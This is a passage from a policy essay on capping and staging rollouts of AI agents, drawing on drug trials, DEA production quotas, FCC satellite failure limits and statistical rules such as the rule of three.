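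Many trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who examine the results as they come in. Often only they know which participants have received the drug and which a placebo (a dummy treatment). The committee recommends that the company continue, change or stop the trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, strongly recommends a committee if participants risk death or serious illness. The FDA requires one only for certain emergency research without consent. The draft also warns that a committee may be of little value in a short trial, and suggests pauses to give it time to meet. A fleet of agents that completes 100,000 tasks a day would also need such pauses.

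### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. On 31 August 1998, Wyeth's RotaShield became the first vaccine against it to win US approval. Researchers already had a hint of a rare side effect called intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that in 27 earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed the condition, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high among the vaccinated infants, but with only six cases the difference could easily have been chance.

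The trials covered several candidate vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield. CDC later estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, so 7,000 infants would have had about one extra case. All five trial cases followed a second or third dose, but the risk later proved highest after the first.

The rotavirus vaccine's label listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and CDC asked doctors to report cases to a national database. By 7 July 1999 the database had 15 reports. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, this number alone didn't prove that the vaccine was causing the condition. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and 14 to 16 infants would be expected to develop the condition by chance in the week after a dose. But doctors don't report every case, and 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill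 within a week of vaccination.

CDC also had data from a study that the FDA had required Wyeth to fund as a condition of approval. Among infants vaccinated in the previous week, the rate of intussusception was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. This estimate was based on so few cases that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Data from Minnesota also suggested a higher risk. On 16 July, CDC advised doctors to postpone vaccination until November, though it acknowledged that the evidence was inconclusive. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm.

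Larger studies confirmed the suspected link to intussusception. The risk was more than 30 times as high as normal 3 to 7 days after the first dose, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* puts the excess risk at one case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants.

The bowel obstruction was fairly easy to find because it appeared within days, X-rays could confirm it, and few other vaccines had ever prompted such a report. A rarer harm, such as the paralysis that the oral polio vaccine caused about once per million doses, is harder to find, and CDC notes that harms with a delayed onset are harder still to trace. If a web agent sends a user's savings to a fraudster, the harm is relatively easy to find because the loss appears on a bank statement. But if an agent leaks personal data, people may not notice the harm for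 a year, or ever connect it to the agent.

### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Merck's trial enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries, and a trial of a competing vaccine, Rotarix, enrolled about 63,000. Most vaccines go on sale after trials of 5,000 to 10,000 people. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (2008), by the Merck statisticians and researchers Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, describes two rules that the company set before its trial began. An FDA advisory committee unanimously approved the rules in May 2000.

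The first rule told the monitoring board when to consider stopping. Half the infants received the vaccine and half a placebo, so if the vaccine was harmless, each case of intussusception was equally likely to occur in either group. For *t* cases in total, the boundary was in effect the smallest number of vaccine cases *v* for which

P(*X* ≥ *v*) ≤ 0.025

where *X* is the number of heads in *t* tosses of a fair coin. If the first five cases had all been vaccinated infants, the chance of this with a harmless vaccine would have been 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is not quite enough. Six out of six has a chance of 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and would have crossed the boundary. The board checked the count after every confirmed case. A separate boundary covered the first seven days after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous.

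The second rule determined when Merck could stop recruiting. The company would start with at least 60,000 infants and add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000, until the 95% confidence interval excluded a tenfold increase in risk. The first 60,000 weren't enough, so Merck added another 10,000. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group within 42 days of a dose. The upper end of the confidence interval was a 6.4-fold increase.

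Merck had simulated the rules 10,000 times for each level of risk. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of causing a false alarm, while one that raised the risk at least sixfold would almost certainly have stopped the trial. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of stopping it. A trial like this would therefore probably have caught RotaShield's side effect before launch, but it would have delayed the launch by several years.

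Even a trial of 70,000 infants was too small to detect the new vaccines' smaller risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites later studies from the United States, Mexico and other countries that found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had between 0.3 and 2 extra cases.

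A staged cap on agents could use the same pair of rules. One would allow the regulator to stop the rollout after any serious harm, and the other would set when the cap could rise. If the regulator and the deployer agreed on both rules before the first agent started, neither could change them after seeing the results. The drawback is that the deployer, like Merck, couldn't know in advance how long the rollout would take or how much it would cost.

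### Restricted distribution

The FDA approves some dangerous drugs only with a programme that controls each prescription. A current example is iPLEDGE, which covers isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients must enrol, and patients who could become pregnant need regular negative pregnancy tests. The pharmacist must check that the system authorises the prescription before dispensing the drug.

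The programme tries to make each use of the drug safer, without limiting the number of patients. It works at the pharmacy counter, where someone can still refuse to dispense the drug. An equivalent for agents would be a register of deployers whose agents may move money, which banks would check before processing a payment. This could supplement a cap, or replace one where the danger comes from a few kinds of use. However, a missed deadline or a fault in the register could delay a legitimate payment by someone who poses no risk, just as it can delay a prescription.

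### Production quotas and drug shortages

Each year the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) caps how much of each tightly controlled drug, such as morphine or amphetamine, all American manufacturers together may produce. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) bases the totals on estimates of medical, scientific and industrial need, plus exports and reserves. The caps are meant to leave less for theft and illegal resale. DEA then gives each factory its own quota.

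Whether these quotas cause shortages is in dispute. Patients have had trouble getting stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) since October 2022, and injectable opioids have been in short supply since 2017. Brookings' *Fixing the controlled substance quota system* (2026) argues that the quotas turn ordinary disruptions into long shortages. The DEA makes about 4,000 quota decisions a year and often grants a factory's allowance in installments. It also limits each factory's stocks to a percentage of recent sales, so a company trying to replace a competitor's lost output may not be able to hold enough raw material, while the competitor's quota can remain unused.

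The DEA replies that shortages can come from manufacturing faults, supply problems and other causes outside its control. It says injectable opioids use less than 5% of the relevant national quotas, so raising those quotas wouldn't usually help. Brookings accepts the 5% figure and blames the rules for individual factories instead. For ADHD drugs, Brookings contends that the DEA sets the national quota too low by relying on past sales, which can't exceed the quota even if demand does. The DEA answers that it also uses FDA forecasts and current prescription data.

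The DEA has changed some of these totals. Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* reported that in October 2025 the agency raised the quota for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient in Adderall, by 25%, but denied that medical demand exceeded the old limit. In November 2026, the DEA adjusted that year's quotas for several ADHD drugs and the opioid hydromorphone under a law on shortages. In May, it had proposed collecting more data on manufacturers' production cycles. Wosińska and Graham (2026) responded in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas* that such data help only if the agency has the flexibility to act on them.

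None of this shows how much the quotas contribute to the shortages. Quotas don't cause contamination at a factory, but taking months to reassign them could plausibly make it harder for other factories to replace the lost supply.

A cap on agents could bias measurements of demand in the same way. Suppose customers want 5,000 web agents but the cap is 1,000. Usage records will show only 1,000. If the regulator raised the cap by 10% a year based on those records, the cap would take 17 years to meet demand, even if demand stayed at 5,000. The regulator would also need to count refused requests, though deployers might inflate those to get a higher cap.

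Brookings also objects that a quota restricts supply to patients and drug dealers alike. Brookings prefers rules on prescribing and dispensing, which apply where the misuse happens. The objection also applies to a cap on agents that make independent mistakes, but much less to a cap meant to prevent congestion.

### The cost of delay

People can die because safety rules keep a good treatment from them. A regulator that approves a harmful drug can expect to face the victims, but people who die waiting for a useful drug rarely know that it would have saved them. This gives the regulator an incentive to be too cautious.

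RotaShield is a good test of the argument because its benefits and harms differed so much between rich and poor countries. In the United States, rotavirus killed about 20 children a year and hospitalized 50,000. Vaccinating 4 million infants a year would have caused roughly 400 to 800 extra bowel obstructions, most of them treatable. The CDC has said it withdrew its recommendation partly because of a belief that oral rehydration could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus in the United States.

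Rotavirus killed an estimated 600,000 young children a year worldwide. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that it took another eight years of research before new vaccines reached the market. If RotaShield had reached a tenth of the world's children over those eight years and prevented half of the rotavirus deaths among them, it would have saved 240,000 lives. Because about 130 million children were born each year, it would also have caused about 10,000 to 20,000 extra cases of intussusception. Even if all of those cases had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved far more children than it killed.

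The calculation is only illustrative, because poor countries might not have bought RotaShield and the vaccine might have worked less well there. But it shows that a decision that was defensible for American infants could have done great harm to infants elsewhere.

Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, is the best-known example of a delay in approval that prevented harm. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve it without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries where it was on sale, and the delay spared the United States most of that harm. Suspending the RotaShield vaccine also prevented harm, since CDC found no cases linked to it among children vaccinated after 16 July 1999.

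The right amount of caution depends on what people lose by waiting. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strong the evidence for a drug should be to minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. Trials conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. The paper's best figure was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

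A similar calculation is possible for agents. Suppose a full fleet of medical agents would save two lives a day if it works as intended, but would cost ten a day if it has a hidden fault. A regulator considers a small 90-day trial that would certainly reveal the fault, which would otherwise go unnoticed for the same 90 days. If *q* is the chance of a fault, the trial saves lives on balance when

10*q* > 2(1 − *q*)

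This means *q* must be more than one in six. If the trial had only a 50% chance of finding the fault, *q* would have to exceed two in seven (about 29%), counting only those 90 days. Delaying an agent that buys kettles does much less harm, so even a small chance of serious harm could justify the delay. This is another reason to set a different cap for each class of agent.

### Proposals for an AI version of the FDA

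In *An FDA for Algorithms*, Tutt (2017) proposed a new federal agency that would sort algorithms by how dangerous they are. The agency could restrict how people use them and keep some off the market until trials showed that they were safe and effective. In May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly called for an FDA-like safety review before wide deployment, giving a US Senate committee the example of a product going to 100 million people. His proposal is closer to a volume cap because the need for review depends partly on the number of users.

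In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that drug-style approval would suit the most advanced models without major changes. The product to be approved is hard to define. Nobody can yet list the possible harms with much confidence, and some could spread from one system or user to others. Several companies may also share responsibility for a single system. Carpenter and Ezell still leave approval open as an option, and suggest that experience with other AI rules and better testing methods could reduce these problems.

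Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in a few hands. A volume cap avoids part of this objection because it leaves companies free to develop models, but scarce deployment permits could also favour large firms.

### Running a drug-style trial of AI agents

A drug trial tests one product. Merck gave infants the final formulation of RotaTeq, and the results would have been much less informative if the company had changed the formulation every month. RotaShield's early record had this problem because the 10,054 vaccinated infants included thousands who had received something other than RotaShield. A deployer would make the same mistake by counting tasks done by three successive models as one safety record.

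Merck also knew which harm to look for and when. Intussusception has a clear medical definition, and staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, completing the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. A deployer could similarly ask users one week and six weeks after a purchase whether the goods arrived and whether any money was missing, though such questions would not reveal a harm that nobody had thought of.

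A cap can make it easier to arrange a control group. If 5,000 people apply for a web agent and the cap allows 1,000, a lottery can decide who gets one, and the other 4,000 become the control group. Suppose 3 of the 1,000 agent users (0.3%) lose money to fraud, compared with 20 of the 4,000 people who shop for themselves (0.5%). These numbers are too small to prove that the agent is safer, but without the comparison, three victims might seem like a reason to withdraw it.

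The comparison fails if the agents affect the control group. When 1,000 agents buy the best concert tickets within seconds, people without agents do worse, which makes the agents look better than they are. The regulator could allow agents in some cities or on some websites and compare those with others that have none. This would need a larger trial, because people in the same city tend to have similar experiences.

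Consent is harder to reproduce with AI agents. The parents of the infants in Merck's trial consented, and the FDA's advisers had the consent form revised to explain the risk better. The user of a web agent can also consent to a trial, but a restaurant that receives its false bookings can't, and neither can a person whose data it leaks. At the first stage, the regulator could limit the agent to shops and services that have volunteered. It could also require the deployer to compensate outsiders the agent harms. Once the agent can use the open internet, most of those it might harm won't have volunteered. The FDA requires an independent monitoring committee for emergency research done without participants' consent, and there is a similar case for requiring one when a rollout of agents puts outsiders at risk.

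## Limits on satellites, automated calls and messages in telecom regulation

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets one satellite operator keep launching until its dead satellites add up to a fixed limit, whereas drug regulators ask for evidence in advance. Of the telecom designs considered here, this is the best model for deciding how large a fleet of AI agents may become, because the allowed size depends on how often the fleet fails. It would be too slow to stop agents in an emergency, and permission that expires every few minutes would work better for that purpose. Tying volume to a sender's verified identity would support both approaches, but a verified sender can still run unsafe agents.

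### The Starlink authorisations

SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch 29,988 second-generation Starlink internet satellites. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022) allowed 7,500 and deferred a decision on the rest, citing concerns about orbital debris and space safety. NASA had warned against assuming that a fleet of this size would be free of errors. It also estimated that the full fleet could put a Starlink satellite in every image taken by the telescopes that search for dangerous asteroids.

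The FCC held back three-quarters of SpaceX's request, but the company's total allowance hardly changed. SpaceX already had permission for 7,518 other satellites, which it agreed to include in the new fleet. Its total allowance, including 4,408 first-generation satellites, went from 11,926 to 11,908.

The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (January 2026) allowed another 7,500 second-generation satellites, for a total of 15,000, and deferred the remaining 14,988. The agency had first reviewed how the satellites already in orbit were performing. This resembles a staged cap, but the FCC used its own judgement of the record instead of a threshold fixed in advance.

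The FCC approved the increase even though SpaceX had not yet tested its upgraded satellites in orbit, so the new design benefited from the old one's record. A new AI model would benefit in the same way if a deployer's permit for an earlier model carried over to it.

SpaceX must also have half of its authorised satellites in operation by 1 December 2028 and the rest by 1 December 2031. The FCC adopted new satellite licensing rules in July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that an operator that misses such a deadline can lose priority in the use of radio spectrum. Deadlines discourage companies from holding unused permits. A similar deadline for AI agents could do harm by pushing a deployer to start more agents than its customers want.

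### Counting years in orbit

A working satellite can steer away from a collision, but a dead one can't, and it stays dangerous until it falls into the atmosphere and burns up. LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects in orbit, suggested that the FCC measure this danger in "object years". If *n* satellites have failed and satellite *i* will stay in orbit for *L*ᵢ years after its failure, SpaceX must stop launching when

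*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ > 100

The count covers satellites that lose the ability to manoeuvre after leaving the low orbit where the rocket releases them. Suppose a fleet has had the following failures:

| Failed satellites | Years in orbit after failure, each | Object years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 in a higher orbit | 5 | 60 |
| 30 in a lower orbit | 0.8 | 24 |
| 8 that were already descending | 0.1 | 0.8 |
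| Total: 50 | | 84.8 |

Three more failures in the higher orbit would bring the total to 99.8, and launches could continue. A fourth would bring it to 104.8, and launches would have to stop. The 12 failed satellites in the higher orbit make up about a quarter of the failures but 71% of the total, because each endangers other satellites for much longer.

If SpaceX crosses the limit, the 2026 order bars it from launching more satellites until the FCC has approved a licence change with a new plan for reducing failures or the risk they cause. This applies even if the dead satellites fall in the meantime, but SpaceX doesn't have to remove any working satellites.

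SpaceX objected in 2022 that the formula was new, untested and based on arbitrary factors. The FCC agreed that the formula was new and untested, but pointed out that a fleet of this size was too. The agency estimated that the limit corresponded to 20 or more failures at around 500 kilometres.

The number of failures needed to exceed the limit depends on the orbit. In the summer of 2026, SpaceX had a dead satellite at about 463 kilometres that it expected to fall within 0.81 years. It would take 124 such failures to exceed the limit, compared with 21 if each satellite stayed up for five years. SpaceX can therefore have more failures without exceeding the limit if it flies its satellites lower. The FCC has approved its plan to move satellites from about 530 kilometres to about 480.

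The FCC kept the limit at 100 when it doubled the permitted fleet, so a larger fleet has to be more reliable to stay within it. If satellites stay up for five years after failing, 21 failures would exceed the limit, whether they were 0.28% of a fleet of 7,500 or 0.14% of a fleet of 15,000. A total measures the danger to everyone else in orbit better than a failure rate does. California's reports use incidents per mile, which a robotaxi company can keep steady while its total number of incidents grows.

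However, the FCC applies the limit to a single company. If ten operators were under the same condition and each had 99 object years of dead satellites, the total would be 990 object years and none of them would have to stop.

### SpaceX's failures so far

SpaceX (2026) reported a total of 0.81 object years on 1 July, less than 1% of the limit. It listed two second-generation satellites that had failed in June, both from suspected hardware faults. One was the satellite at 463 kilometres. The other fell 22 days after failing, and SpaceX left it out of the total.

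The total also left out failures from earlier years, such as the two SpaceX reported in its first year of operating these satellites. The FCC's condition refers to a "cumulative number" of object years, which could mean that satellites count even after they have fallen. The difference hardly matters with so few failures, but it could determine whether a fleet near the limit had to stop launching. A regulator of agents would therefore need to settle such questions before anyone came close to a limit.

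It is also unclear from the record how much the limit has achieved. SpaceX may have made its satellites more reliable because of the condition, or it may have done so anyway to protect an expensive fleet. The FCC compared the two reported failures with six in the first year of reports on the older satellites. It acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because SpaceX had been flying the older satellites for about two years before those reports began.

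Two rivals, Telesat and Amazon's satellite business (then called Kuiper), asked the FCC to remove the condition. SpaceX did not, and had supported the same condition in other companies' licences. A company with few failures may welcome a rule that its competitors would find harder to meet. The FCC kept the condition, partly because petitions about it were still pending and partly because SpaceX was nowhere near the limit. It is unclear whether the licensing rules of July 2026 will change the condition. According to the FCC (2026), these rules require satellite operators to share data that help them track one another.

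Testing in low orbit may have prevented more trouble than the limit has. SpaceX releases its satellites at low altitude and checks them before raising them, so those that fail come down within days or weeks. In 2023 it rejected 20 second-generation satellites this way, ten times the number that failed later. The FCC required this practice for the first 7,500 satellites. A web agent could similarly start where mistakes are easy to undo, by booking only hotel rooms and restaurant tables that the user can cancel for free.

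### Small risks and near misses

Under its rules, the FCC treats the collision risk of a satellite that can steer as zero unless there is evidence to the contrary. Viasat, another satellite company, argued that this ignores the close passes that SpaceX does not move its satellites to avoid. At the time, SpaceX moved a satellite only if the chance of a collision was above 1 in 100,000. Viasat contended that millions of passes below that threshold add up to a significant risk. For example, two million passes with a one-in-a-million chance each would result in two collisions on average.

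The FCC declined to add up the risks this way because it thought the result might reflect how the models calculate risk more than the actual danger. Small risks do add up, but a sum of a million poor estimates can be badly wrong if they all err in the same direction. A regulator could check the sum against actual losses for agents that make purchases, but not for a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

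SpaceX has since lowered its threshold to about 3 in 10 million. In the six months to the end of May 2026, its second-generation satellites made 142,015 manoeuvres to avoid possible collisions. In 16 other cases, a satellite didn't reduce the risk as intended. Fourteen of these happened because predictions of the other object's path were poor, and two because the website that delivers collision warnings was down.

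A regulator can learn from such reports without waiting for a collision. Deployers of web agents could report how often a bank blocked a suspicious payment or a user cancelled a purchase just in time. A rise in these near misses might reveal a problem before anybody lost money, though it could also mean banks had improved their checks.

### A failure limit for AI agents

An agent's mistake, like a dead satellite, does more damage the longer it lasts. A regulator could count "harm days", the days between a serious harm and its repair, capped at 365 for a harm that nobody repairs. The limit for the hypothetical web agent might be 500 harm days in any 90-day period.

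With 1,000 instances and one serious harm per million tasks, the agent causes nine serious harms in 90 days on average. If users get their money back after 20 days, the total is 180 harm days. If they get it back after 60 days, the total is 540 and the fleet must stop growing. The deployer could stay within the limit by compensating users sooner, even if its agents made as many mistakes.

The largest fleet that would stay within the limit on average is

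*N* = *H* / (90 × *k* × *p* × *d*)

where *H* is the limit in harm days, *k* the tasks per instance per day, *p* the chance of serious harm per task and *d* the average number of days to repair it. With *k* at 100, *p* at one in a million and *d* at 20, the limit of 500 allows about 2,800 instances. If the agent is ten times as dangerous, it allows about 280. If the agents work ten times as fast, the number also falls to 280, which solves a problem that a fixed cap on instances has. The regulator doesn't need to know *p* in advance, because the harms themselves use up the allowance.

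Harm from an AI agent would be much harder to detect than a dead satellite. SpaceX knows when a satellite stops responding, and companies such as LeoLabs can track it from the ground. An agent's purchase from a fraudulent shop can go unnoticed, so the deployer that asks its customers the fewest questions could report the fewest harm days. To prevent this, the regulator would need to collect reports from banks and users or check a random sample of purchases itself.

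The consequences of crossing the limit would also have to be different. A ban on launches leaves existing satellites operating, often for years. But an agent instance may last only minutes, so a ban on starting new ones would soon shut down the whole fleet. If the regulator only wanted to stop growth, it would have to freeze the number of instances running at the same time and let the deployer replace those that finish.

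Like California's fleet restrictions, a failure limit takes effect only after harm has occurred, so it doesn't suit catastrophic or irreparable harms. Twice-yearly reports like SpaceX's would also be too slow for agents. Deployers would have to report serious harms within a day or so, and the regulator would still need a quicker way to stop the agents.

### Automated calls and limits per recipient

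A limit on automated calls can protect the person who answers the phone without capping a company's total calls. The same approach could protect shops, restaurants and websites from agents. The figures in the following examples are invented to show how each design works.

Suppose each company may make two automated calls a month to any one home. A company with a list of a million homes could still make 2 million calls a month. A household on the lists of 200 companies could get 400 calls a month, even if every company complied. Fully protecting the household would require counting the calls from all companies together or letting the household refuse them.

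AI agents might call a small restaurant that takes bookings by phone. If each deployer's agents are allowed five calls a day to the restaurant, ten deployers can make 50 calls, which might be more than the staff can answer. The restaurant could instead set one limit for all agents, perhaps 20 calls a day, and send the rest to an online booking page. The rule would have to cover a synthetic voice that generates its replies during the call, as well as a recording.

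A limit on calls works well against congestion but does little about fraud. Criminals who steal money are unlikely to obey it, and many may need only one call per victim. Even if unwanted calls fell after the limit took effect, phone companies might have caused the drop by blocking more of them.

### Messages and verified senders

A regulator or a phone network could let a business send more text messages once its identity is verified. For example, an unverified business might be allowed 1,000 messages a day and a verified one 50,000. New senders could start immediately, and fraudsters would find it harder to reach a million people in a morning.

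The limit has to apply to the business, not each phone number. Otherwise, an unverified sender with 50 numbers could send 50,000 messages a day without anyone checking it. A deployer could get around a limit on agents per account in the same way, by spreading agents over many accounts. On Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, a quota per verified owner would have been much harder to inflate than a quota per agent.

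Identity is a poor measure of safety, however. An established retailer with a real address may run a badly designed agent, while a careful start-up may have few documents to show. If verified deployers could run 50 times as many agents as unverified ones, the retailer's agents could do 50 times as much harm before anyone noticed. Verification is more useful for establishing which deployer is responsible for a failure and who must pay for it. If the regulator could enforce it, verification would also stop deployers from escaping their records by opening new accounts.

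### Permission that expires

In some shared radio bands, a device must get permission from a database before it transmits. The permission lasts for a limited time, and the device must stop transmitting if it can't renew it. The database's operator therefore doesn't have to find a device and switch it off. This system lets many users share a band while others keep priority.

Agents could work under the same kind of permission. Suppose each instance needs a permit that lasts ten minutes. If a deployer's agents start buying from fake shops, the regulator refuses to renew their permits. If renewals are spread evenly over time, half the fleet stops within five minutes and the rest within ten. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took hours to draw in most of its participants, so ten-minute permits would have expired soon enough to interrupt it once someone noticed.

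The permits would also provide a count of running agents. If every instance, including each sub-agent, needs its own permit, the number of valid permits is the number of instances allowed to run. The regulator could enforce a cap on concurrent agents by issuing no more permits than the cap allows.

A short permit requires a very reliable database. With ten-minute permits, the database handles 100 renewals a minute for 1,000 agents, and 10 million a minute, or about 167,000 a second, for 100 million agents. If it fails for longer than ten minutes, every agent stops, which is a new kind of correlated failure. A one-hour grace period would keep agents running through a short outage, but it would also give a dangerous fleet another hour if the deployer could make a refusal look like a lost connection.

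Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. A web agent might have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, or cancelled an old reservation before making a new one. The rule could let an agent finish the action it has started but not begin another, and require it to tell the user what remains. Agents that control a power grid or look after patients would need a safe way to hand over to a person before stopping.

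### Combining the three designs

For the web agent, a regulator could use expiring permits to enforce a cap that depends on failures. A verified deployer might start with 1,000 ten-minute permits and could apply for more if it stayed below 500 harm days over 90 days. If the deployer crossed that limit, the regulator would renew only as many permits as were already in use. If serious harms suddenly multiplied, the regulator could cut the number to 100 within ten minutes, without waiting for the next report.

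Tracking failures and renewing permits would be excessive for an agent that only compares kettle prices. Verified identity and a limit on requests to each website would probably be enough, because the likely harm is congestion. Tracking and renewal are worth the effort for an agent that can make payments.

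## What a capped rollout can prove

A capped rollout can provide good evidence about mistakes an agent makes on individual tasks, if somebody notices them within a few weeks. It provides much weaker evidence about faults that all the copies share, and almost none about harms that arise only with more agents than the cap allows. A regulator needs to consider these limits before raising a cap because of a clean record.

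### The rule of three

Suppose a web agent completes *n* tasks and none of them ends in serious harm. The agent may be safe, or it may have been lucky. If each task has a chance *p* of ending in serious harm, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* harmless tasks in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

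*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, traces this "rule of three" to papers from 1981 and 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication with a procedure. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

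The web agent must complete 3 million tasks without causing serious harm to support a claim of at most one serious harm per million tasks. If each agent completes 100 tasks a day, 1,000 agents would take 30 days and 10,000 agents would take three days.

If the true rate is one in 10,000, those 3 million tasks cause about 300 serious harms, or $6 million of damage at $20,000 each. The total is the same for both fleets if nobody intervenes. But suppose victims take a week to notice their losses. With 1,000 agents, about 70 people have lost money when the first reports arrive. With 10,000 agents, the test has been over for days by then and all 300 harms have happened. The regulator may already have raised the cap because nobody had reported any harm.

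### How strict the gate should be

Requiring a perfect record keeps out most dangerous agents, but it also holds back many good ones. A longer trial that tolerates two serious harms is just as strict with an agent that causes one per million tasks, and much fairer to safer agents:

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of no harms in 3 million tasks | Chance of at most two in 6.3 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
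| 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | 22% | 39% |
| 1 in 5 million | 55% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% | 97% |

With 1,000 agents, the longer test takes 63 days instead of 30. The regulator has to choose between the two tests before the rollout starts. If the deployer could continue to the long test after failing the short one, an agent with a rate of one in a million would pass about 8% of the time instead of 5%, and more chances to pass would raise that figure further.

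### A three-step schedule

These figures are enough to build a staged cap for the web agent:

| Step | Cap | Condition for moving up | Shortest time | Harms a day if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 instances | At most 2 serious harms in 6.3 million tasks | 63 days, plus 42 of follow-up | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 instances | At most 20 serious harms in 30 million tasks | 30 days, plus 42 of follow-up | 100 |
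| 3 | 100,000 instances | None; the cap returns to 10,000 after more than 100 serious harms in a week | No limit | 1,000 |

The 42 days of follow-up give users time to discover a missing parcel or an unexpected charge. The fleet keeps working at the same size during that time. Reaching 100,000 instances takes at least 177 days.

In step 1, a third serious harm ends the trial early, because the agent can no longer pass. An agent with a serious-harm rate of one in 10,000 would cause its third in about seven hours, although late reports would let it do more damage before anyone knew.

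In step 2, an agent that exactly met the one-in-a-million standard would cause 30 serious harms on average and have about a 4% chance of causing 20 or fewer. An agent twice as safe would pass about 92% of the time. In step 3, an agent at the standard would cause about 70 serious harms a week and very rarely more than 100, so a count above 100 would probably mean that something had changed.

### Driverless cars and the miles they need

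The same arithmetic once made driverless cars look almost impossible to test. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far the cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers. They used American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles:

| What the cars have to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
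|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By the same rule, the 50,000 driverless miles that California requires before a robotaxi launch are enough to rule out only failure rates above one per 17,000 miles.

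For the last row, Kalra and Paddock used

*n* = *λ*₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*λ*₀ − *λ*₁)]²

where *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ the car's. The number 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a car that is no better than a human at 5%, and 0.842 gives a car that really is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. If people who shop for themselves suffered one serious harm per million purchases, showing that the web agent was 20% safer would take about 124 million tasks. That is 3.4 years of work for 1,000 agents.

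Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove driverless cars safe by test-driving alone, and recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until many of them were on the road.

Waymo later collected many of those miles by running a robotaxi service. In its own analysis, Waymo compared 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving in five metropolitan areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over the full distance instead of 1,020.

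The human figure comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

The choice of comparison group matters more. Waymo's cars would look only 13% better against RAND's national figure of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. But RAND's figure counts injured people on all American roads, including quiet rural roads and freeways, while Waymo counted vehicles involved in injury crashes on city streets. If a regulator let each deployer choose its own benchmark, the same safety record could show a large improvement or a small one.

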